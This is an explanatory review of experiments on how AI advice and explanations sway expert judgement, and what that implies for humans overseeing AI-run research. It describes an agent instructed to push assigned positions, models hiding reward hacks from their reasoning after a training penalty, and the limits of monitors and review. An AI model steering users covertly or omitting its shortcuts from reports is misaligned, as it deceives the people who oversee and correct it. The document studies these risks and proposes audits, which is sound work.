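Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption for Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. All had passed a knowledge test, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Just under a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less, according to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten,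 ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Participants spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members a voluntary advice service, which about 40% had joined. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity.

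The analysts therefore had to make four decisions about method before they could recommend anything:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison between farms | Change over time on enrolled farms, minus the change on other farms | Enrolled farms against other farms, with a statistical adjustment for their differences |
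| Farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
| Final recommendation | Extend the service | Stop it |

These decisions can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. If the advice raised yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 3%, the increase in yield per hectare would be enough for the board. But yield per dollar spent would rise by only about 2% (1.05 / 1.03 ≈ 1.02), which would not be enough. Both measures are reasonable and correctly calculated.

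For each of a participant's five decisions, the researchers flipped a virtual coin to pick an option and instructed the agent to favour it. The agent had to argue honestly, without falsifying data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know the agent had an assigned side.

### How far the analysts followed the agent

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four questions about the effect of the agent's side:

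| Outcome | Effect (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four decisions about method | +72 | < .001 |
| Making a given final recommendation | +17 | .069 |
| Making a recommendation that conflicted with the participant's own estimate | +23 | .110 |
| Abandoning a side the participant had already taken | +53 | < .001 |

The first row gives the 86% result as a difference. If people choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points. With no influence from the agent, they would have matched it 50% of the time.

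If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the agent changed about 36% of the decisions, compared with what the same people would have chosen alone. This share is different from both figures above, and it is still a very large effect for random advice. Under that assumption, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent suggested. But a coin flip matches what a person would have chosen anyway half the time, so the agent changed only half of the 72%.

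The agent even influenced people who had already taken a position. According to KIberblick, they switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them. The 53-point effect implies that they switched about 7% of the time when it agreed. This result is based on less data than the first. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position. If the switching analysis covers only the rest, it includes about 46 of the 200 decisions, and the agent would have disagreed with the participant in roughly half of those.

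Research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

### A small direct effect on the final recommendation

The fifth coin flip, which set the agent's view on whether to extend the service, had a much weaker effect, estimated at 17 points. This estimate is not statistically significant, and a rough calculation gives a range of about zero to 35 points for the true effect.

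The agent still appears to have influenced the analysts' final recommendations through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The likely reason is that the earlier decisions determine the estimate, which analysts then compare with the board's threshold. An analyst who has accepted yield per dollar and arrived at an estimate of 2% has good grounds to recommend stopping, whatever the agent argues at the end.

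The 82% needs confirmation. Four coin flips can fall in 16 ways, so there were only about three participants for each combination.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Early registration prevents researchers from choosing their analysis to suit the results. The delay hardly matters for the main finding, because the effect is so large. Participants sided with the agent on about 172 of 200 decisions. Even if the first 17 people had sided with it every time, the other 33 would have done so on 104 of their 132 decisions, or 79%. The delay is a better reason for caution about the borderline results.

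### Two limits of the analyst trial

Both options were defensible on every decision, so following the agent was not an error, and the 86% measures only the agent's influence. The trial can't measure overreliance, error recovery or discrimination, because these can only be measured when there is a right answer. An analyst with no strong opinion about how to weight farms arguably loses nothing by accepting the agent's suggestion, and can spend the time saved on parts of the work that could go wrong.

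The trial also does not isolate the effect of explanations. No group had an agent that favoured the same options without arguing for them, so we cannot tell how many analysts would have followed the suggestion alone.

Participants may have followed the agent for other reasons. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal one hears, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The agent usually spoke first, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. It also wrote the code, so going along with it may have taken less effort than redirecting it. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests they were going along with the agent rather than being persuaded by it.

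Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the arguments had persuaded participants or they had just gone along with the suggestions. Someone who had accepted a suggestion out of convenience would probably have used the same arguments to defend it, since they were already on the screen.

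The setting may have made people easier to influence. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and there was only one task. The agent was instructed to take a side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. But Claude was not neutral even without those instructions. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned side settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Assigning sides by coin flip revealed an influence that would otherwise have pushed nearly everyone in the same direction.

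### Fewer outright mistakes with the agent

A small group did the same analysis without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Median working time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

新智元 reports that this group had 11 people, so the comparison is between about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the article also reports that the 11 people chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they work, which may explain some of the gap.

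The two findings are compatible, because an agent can prevent coding mistakes and still decide the judgement calls. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't notice that the agent decided those calls, since neither option is a mistake.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same AI agent to take a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less.

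Expertise seems to have mattered more there than in Anthropic's trial, perhaps because experts can recognise an invalid solution but can't tell which of two equally defensible answers is right. The contrast is only suggestive, because the 20 professionals chose how much to delegate, and those who delegated most may have been people who would have struggled anyway.

### Screening proposals with and without reasons

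In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) showed people the same AI recommendations either alone or with written reasons. The analyst trial lacked this comparison.

They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose and awards up to $1 million in funding. The 228 participants screened 48 real proposals from its 2024 competition on fair access to health care. For each proposal, they decided whether it met the minimum standard for the next round. Seventy-two participants counted as experts, which meant that they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 came from the wider community. (The researchers had planned for about 400 participants, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.)

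The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal and identified the criteria that a rejected proposal failed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale. According to a seminar notice from UMass Amherst, there were 3,002 screener-proposal pairs in total, or about 13 proposals per person.

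Participants who saw AI advice of either kind were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who worked alone. The effect of the reasons depended on what the AI recommended:

| AI recommendation | Effect of adding reasons on how often people followed it |
|---|---|
| Pass | No significant difference |
| Reject on objective criteria | No significant difference |
| Reject on subjective criteria | +12 percentage points |

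Objective criteria concern facts that a screener can check, and subjective ones call for personal judgement. If the AI rejects a proposal because it includes no test results, the screener can check the proposal for them, and a paragraph of reasons adds little. If the AI rejects it for lack of originality, the screener has nothing to look up and may rely on a fluent paragraph instead. This fits the idea that reasons help people catch errors only when they make the advice easier to check.

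The researchers also tracked participants' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, people who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, especially if the advice came with reasons. Perhaps they had checked the stated facts and found them wrong. But people who already disagreed may have clicked more to find grounds for overruling the AI.

The results were similar for experts and non-experts. However, people counted as experts based on their connection to MIT Solve, which weakens this evidence about expertise because a sponsor, for example, does not necessarily know much about health care.

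### Good proposals turned away

Following advice to reject proposals is only a problem if the proposals were good. A revised version of the paper compares participants' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations improved the quality of decisions when they came without reasons, but not when they came with reasons, even though people followed those more often. The reasons had the strongest effect when the advice was to reject, and they led participants to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have passed. Wright gives no figure for this increase.

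In a hypothetical example, the AI recommends rejecting 100 proposals on subjective grounds, and the panel agrees with 60 of the recommendations. Giving reasons raises the share that people follow from 60% to 72%, whether the AI is right or wrong. This is the same increase as in the experiment.

| Invented example | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals rejected (out of 60) | 36 | 43 |
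| Good proposals rejected (out of 40) | 24 | 29 |
| Decisions that match the panel's | 52 | 54 |

Participants reject five more good proposals, yet they agree with the panel slightly more often. Compliance can rise without changing agreement only if either the panel disagrees with about half of these rejections or the reasons make people follow wrong advice more than right advice.

The researchers favour the second kind of explanation. In a passage that Wright quotes, they write that the reasons "suppress productive overrides", meaning that people correctly overrule the AI less often. In their account, people read the AI's argument instead of checking the proposal. If that is right, the reasons made people worse at telling good advice from bad, which is more harmful than a general rise in agreement.

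The reported results don't settle this because they don't directly compare the quality of decisions made with and without reasons. The panel's verdicts are also opinions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, describes a panel of four experts, and another four might have passed different proposals. With only 48 proposals in the experiment, a few persuasive but mistaken rejections could account for much of the harm.

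Even a small increase in wrongful rejections could be harmful at this stage of a competition, because a good proposal rejected in the first round is eliminated, while reviewers can still reject a weak one that gets through in the next round.

### Whether experts notice the influence

Most of the evidence on awareness comes from the analyst trial. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Although 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent in their explanations. Nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned a side. According to KIberblick, people who had taken the agent's side every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

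The agent argued openly and honestly, and participants could read everything it wrote. Only the coin flip was hidden from them. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind therefore went too far in calling the result a classic case of subliminal manipulation, a comment reported by 新智元.

The 15% is also weaker evidence of unawareness than it first appears, because the researchers had asked participants to justify their choices, and a good justification for using yield per hectare is about farms, not about who suggested it. Someone who adopts a colleague's argument after thinking it over may fairly regard the conclusion as their own. About half the participants felt that the recommendation was mostly theirs, which was not unreasonable, since on the earlier estimate they would have made about 64% of the decisions about method the same way without the agent.

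The trial shows more clearly that the participants' explanations were a poor guide to what had influenced them. The explanations seldom revealed that an agent was involved, let alone that it had determined most of the analysis. The data scientist Stephen Turner similarly concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

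An older experiment without AI offers more direct evidence that experts can misjudge what influences them. According to The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement. Anthropic's trial had no novices for comparison, so it can't show whether experts are less aware of an AI's influence than other people are.

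The screening experiment adds little on awareness, because mouse clicks can show how much attention people paid to the advice but not whether they felt it change their minds. However, the experts were no less susceptible to the reasons than the non-experts, so they had no special ground for assuming that they were immune.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Lane and colleagues recommend that people learn to work critically with AI advice. Neither experiment tested these remedies. Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, because the analysts who had already taken a side still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

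## What the results imply for people who oversee AI research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at AI laboratories, and they often write the summary that a person reads before approving the work. The experiments suggest that these summaries will make people more likely to approve both right and wrong results, unless the summaries offer a quick way to test the result. Nobody has measured this on real AI research, so it is an inference from experiments on used cars and exam questions, and parts of that inference are weak.

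### How people supervise AI research in 2026

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that "leading" here means doing most of a task from a broad instruction. A person supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the output, but does not have to understand it.

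According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate also came largely from AI. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The 26% may well be right, but anyone who wanted to confirm it would have to check the records.

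People see only a small part of what Anthropic's agents do. One monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

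Many scientists check AI output. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

### The argument in four premises

A result that an AI submits for approval is a form of AI advice, and the AI's summary of the work is the explanation. The argument from the experiments then has four premises:

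1. People who oversee AI research often judge it by the AI's own account.
2. An explanation makes people accept more wrong advice, unless it makes the advice easier to check.
3. The accounts that AIs write of their research seldom make the important claims easier to check.
4. Overseers respond to these accounts much as the participants in the experiments responded to explanations.

If all four are true, overseers who read an AI's account will approve more wrong results than overseers who see the results alone.

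The premise about how people judge the work is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotes and indirect measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. No study has measured how often the people who approve research at a laboratory check anything beyond the summary.

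The premise about explanations is too strong. Explanations often raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice, but in several experiments the increase for wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence supports the weaker claim that explanations often make people accept more wrong advice, so the conclusion is weaker too. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the kind of result the AI produces and on who reads it.

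### Which results are cheap to check

| Research output | How a person can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Numbers from code and data | Rerun the code | Whether the code does the right calculation |
| Score on a held-out test (questions kept back from the AI) | Run the test again | Whether the test measures the right thing |
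| Choice of method | Repeat the analysis with other reasonable methods | Which method suits the question |
| Interpretation of an experiment | Look for rival explanations and test them | Whether there is another that nobody thought of |
| Claim that a model is safe | Combine many kinds of evidence | Whether any of it would have revealed the danger |

Lean is a computer language for writing proofs, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to prove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, the conjecture is that every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. Once the program has checked the proof, people can know that the formal statement is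 true without following the argument or trusting a summary of it.

But Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems lists two versions of the problem. Aristotle proved the one that counts 1 as a power of every base, which provides some spare 1s for filling gaps. Its proof does not cover a harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, that leaves out 1 and other small powers. Lean cannot determine which version a mathematician cares about, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original papers, which is still far less work than checking the proof.

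Rerunning code also takes little effort, but it confirms only that the code produces the reported numbers. Finding a mistake in the calculation requires reading the code. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91% and teams led by AI about 37%. The 37% figure is probably out of date, because AI agents have improved quickly. The teams without AI also found more coding errors, so AI assistance may have led teams to miss some errors they would otherwise have caught.

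Choices of method are harder to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A reviewer could reproduce all of these results and still not know which analysis to believe.

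Access to more evidence doesn't always resolve overseers' uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

Claims about safety are among the hardest to check, because they concern what a model might do in situations that nobody has tried. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two groups of experts disagreed despite having access to much of the same evidence, and no test could quickly prove either wrong.

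The premise that explanations seldom make claims easier to check holds for choices of method and claims about safety, but not for a Lean proof, as long as the reviewer gets the Lean file and not just a description of it.

Even a quick check only works if someone does it. Looking up a reference takes a minute, yet *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented.

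### Two more missed errors a week

Suppose a laboratory's AI produces 200 results a week, of which 20 are wrong. In the used-car experiment, people corrected 43.8% of wrong advice with the plainest display and 35.4% with the fullest. At those rates, reviewers would miss about 11 of the 20 errors with the plainest display and about 13 with the fullest. The drop in the correction rate is uncertain, and it came from separate verdicts as well as explanations, so these figures are only illustrative.

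At the acceptance rates in that experiment, the fuller display would also reduce the number of correct results that reviewers wrongly reject each week from about 58 to 41, out of 180. The fuller display does more harm than good only if a missed error is more than about ten times as harmful as a rejected correct result. That is unlikely for an error in a minor speed improvement, but quite possible for a flaw in a test that the laboratory uses to decide whether a model is safe.

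The volume of results can matter more than the display. If E results are wrong, a share c of them reaches a reviewer, and reviewers correct a share r of the errors they see, then

missed errors = E(1 − cr)

The table below keeps the error rate at 10% and assumes that reviewers pick results at random and that unread results go through.

| Results a week | Results reviewed | Recovery | Errors caught | Errors missed |
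|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 43.8% | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 35.4% | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 43.8% | 8.8 | 91.2 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 35.4% | 7.1 | 92.9 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 35.4% | 14.2 | 85.8 |

When output grows fivefold but review time does not, reviewers miss about 91 errors with the plain display and 93 with the full one, nearly all of them in results that nobody read.

In the last row, the fuller account lets reviewers work twice as fast. This is plausible because people in the fact-checking experiment worked more than twice as fast with ChatGPT's explanations as with the source passages. These reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in what they read, but they read twice as much and catch more errors in total. So an explanation that increases overreliance can still be worth having if review time is the scarcest resource.

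The laboratory could instead ask reviewers to look at all 1,000 results in the time they used to spend on 200. Each result would then get a fifth of the time, and recovery would probably fall. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated requests from an agent stop attending to what they approve.

### How overseers differ from the people in the experiments

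Overseers usually know the field, can rerun code or ask for another experiment, and can take days over a decision, whereas most participants in the experiments had one screen and a few minutes. Scientists also seem to know what they want to check. Several of the 17 scientists interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* said they compare AI answers with the original publications. The interviews suggest that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed.

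Expertise has limits, since professional analysts sided with their agent on 86% of decisions about method that had two reasonable answers. Using AI may also erode expertise. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't. Someone who learns a research field with AI may likewise be less able to oversee an AI working in it.

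The experimenters knew which advice was wrong, but people who oversee AI research may take months to find out that a result was wrong, or may never find out. That gives them little chance to learn which kinds of error they miss.

The account can also leave out what the AI did. AI systems sometimes take a *reward hack*, a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that detects the test cases instead of solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks missing from the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to the report's figures as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

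Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by about 26%. If the number of hacks rose by that much, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, so someone who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was cheating less.

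Google did not use the run in any model it released. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. The result shows what one kind of training can do, but not how often models now in use leave out their shortcuts. Most of the experiments did not include this problem. A participant could compare the drawn maze path with the maze, but a reviewer can't examine a shortcut that the summary omits unless it is recorded elsewhere.

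Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing, because people sometimes prefer an appealing answer to an accurate one.

Overseers' skills and tools should give them a clear advantage over the participants when they check code and test scores. For safety claims, the experiments may understate the problem, because overseers often have no right answer to learn from and have to rely on a record that may be incomplete.

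### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether a result is right should say so. Experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggest that people seldom do this once they have an AI's answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first four experiments, some participants could ask the AI for its answer, and in the fifth, its answer appeared automatically.

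| Share of questions on which people declined to answer | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with the AI got 9.2% of answers right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, found that it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

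Participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 3, people with the AI and money at stake got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

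Relying on the AI's advice could have been sensible even though the advice was usually wrong. Participants did not know that the AI would fail on these questions, and an AI's answer is normally some evidence. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, answering would have been a better choice than declining. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the high error rate rules out sensible delegation. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right. The experiments also compared AI answers with no AI, so they can't show what explanations add.

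The result is most relevant to questions that reviewers could not answer alone, such as whether a model would hide its abilities during a test. A reviewer who might well have said the evidence was too thin may feel informed enough to approve after reading an AI's fluent explanation, even if they know no more about the evidence than before. Adding a "can't tell" button will probably not be enough, because the participants had that option throughout. It would make more sense to ask reviewers, before they read the explanation, what they could establish on their own, though nobody has tried this in research review.

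### What laboratories could do

| Measure | Evidence that it helps people catch errors |
|---|---|
| Ask the AI for something people can check | Moderate, from mazes and factual questions |
| Record a view before reading the AI's account | Mixed |
| Plant known errors and measure recovery | Sound as a measurement, but nobody has tested whether it improves review |
| Have people explain the work without AI | Indirect |

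The first measure has the best support. Drawn paths reduced overreliance in large mazes, and links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In research, reviewers can similarly ask for the Lean file, the code with its data, every run including the failed ones, and a test the AI has not seen. They should get these with the summary or before it, since people seemed to benefit less from links when they also had an explanation. If no such test exists, reviewers can ask what observation would show the claim is wrong.

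The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should record their own view before seeing the AI's advice. Cognitive forcing helped in the meal experiment but not in the heart-sound trial. Reviewers usually can't predict a research result, but they can write down which method they would use and what size of effect would surprise them. This leaves a record that the AI did not influence. If reviewers abandon their recorded view nearly every time the AI disagrees, the laboratory learns that their approval adds little.

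*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight is itself a kind of test, and that someone has to establish how reliable it is. A laboratory can do this directly by taking results it knows to be right, planting mistakes in some of them, and mixing them all into the normal stream of work. It then counts how many of the mistakes reviewers catch. It is just as important to check whether reviewers accept the unaltered results, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise recommends measuring both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

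Fifty planted errors are enough for a rough measurement. The margin of error on recovery is then at most about 14 percentage points, so a laboratory can tell whether reviewers catch most errors or hardly any. Comparing two displays takes many more. To distinguish reliably between recovery of 43.8% and 35.4%, a laboratory would need about 530 planted errors for each display, which would take about two years at five a week per display.

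Planted errors may also be easier to find than the AI's own, and the laboratory has to remove them before anyone builds on them. It could therefore also use real errors that were discovered later. Bodkin and colleagues describe two related proposals by Chan and colleagues, which are to tell an AI to sabotage experiments and see whether the oversight system detects it, and to go back over known defects and find out who had reviewed them. The sabotage test, as described, mainly concerns automated monitors, so a laboratory would have to adapt it to test people.

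Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without using AI. If they don't understand the work, releases that depend on it stop until they do. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

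Nobody has run a trial of these audits. The case for them rests partly on older research by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more. An audit also tests only whether a team understands its analysis, and a team can clearly explain an analysis that used the wrong method.

Asking a second AI to review the first one's work takes little effort and may catch many errors. But *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that agreement between models is not independent evidence, since two copies of a model can miss the same errors.

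### When an AI's account helps people find the error

The best objection to all this is that reviewers need explanations. A project may involve hundreds of agents and far more code than anyone can read. Without an account of what the agents did, a reviewer would not know where to start, so having checkable files would be of little use.

An invented example shows how much an account can help. An analysis has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20. With no guidance, the chance of finding the error is 20%. Now suppose the AI names ten steps that it considers risky, and the error is among them 60% of the time. A reviewer who checks those ten and ten others at random will find it with probability

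0.60 + 0.40 × 10/90 ≈ 64%

If the error is among the ten named steps only 10% of the time, the chance of finding it falls to 20%, the same as with no guidance. If the AI steers reviewers away from the error, the ten random checks still give them some chance of finding it. The account is useful for deciding where to look as long as the steps it names are more likely than the others to contain errors. Planting errors would show whether they are.

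A reviewer can use an AI's account of its work to decide what to check. In most of the experiments, people instead read an explanation and then decided whether to believe the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a new training method halves a model's error rate, and mentions that it left out 12 failed runs. A reviewer opens the original logs, puts the 12 runs back in and finds that the improvement disappears. The reviewer learned about the runs from the AI, but the correction still works as a check on the AI because it is based on the logs, which would have contained the same data whatever the AI had written.

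If the reviewer instead asks the AI whether leaving out the runs was reasonable, and changes a sentence after reading its reply, the correction depends on the same source as the mistake. Asking may still improve the report, because a contradiction in the AI's account would show that something is wrong, but a consistent account wouldn't show that the result is right. If the AI had never mentioned the failed runs, the reviewer could have found them only by counting the runs in a log that the AI could not edit.
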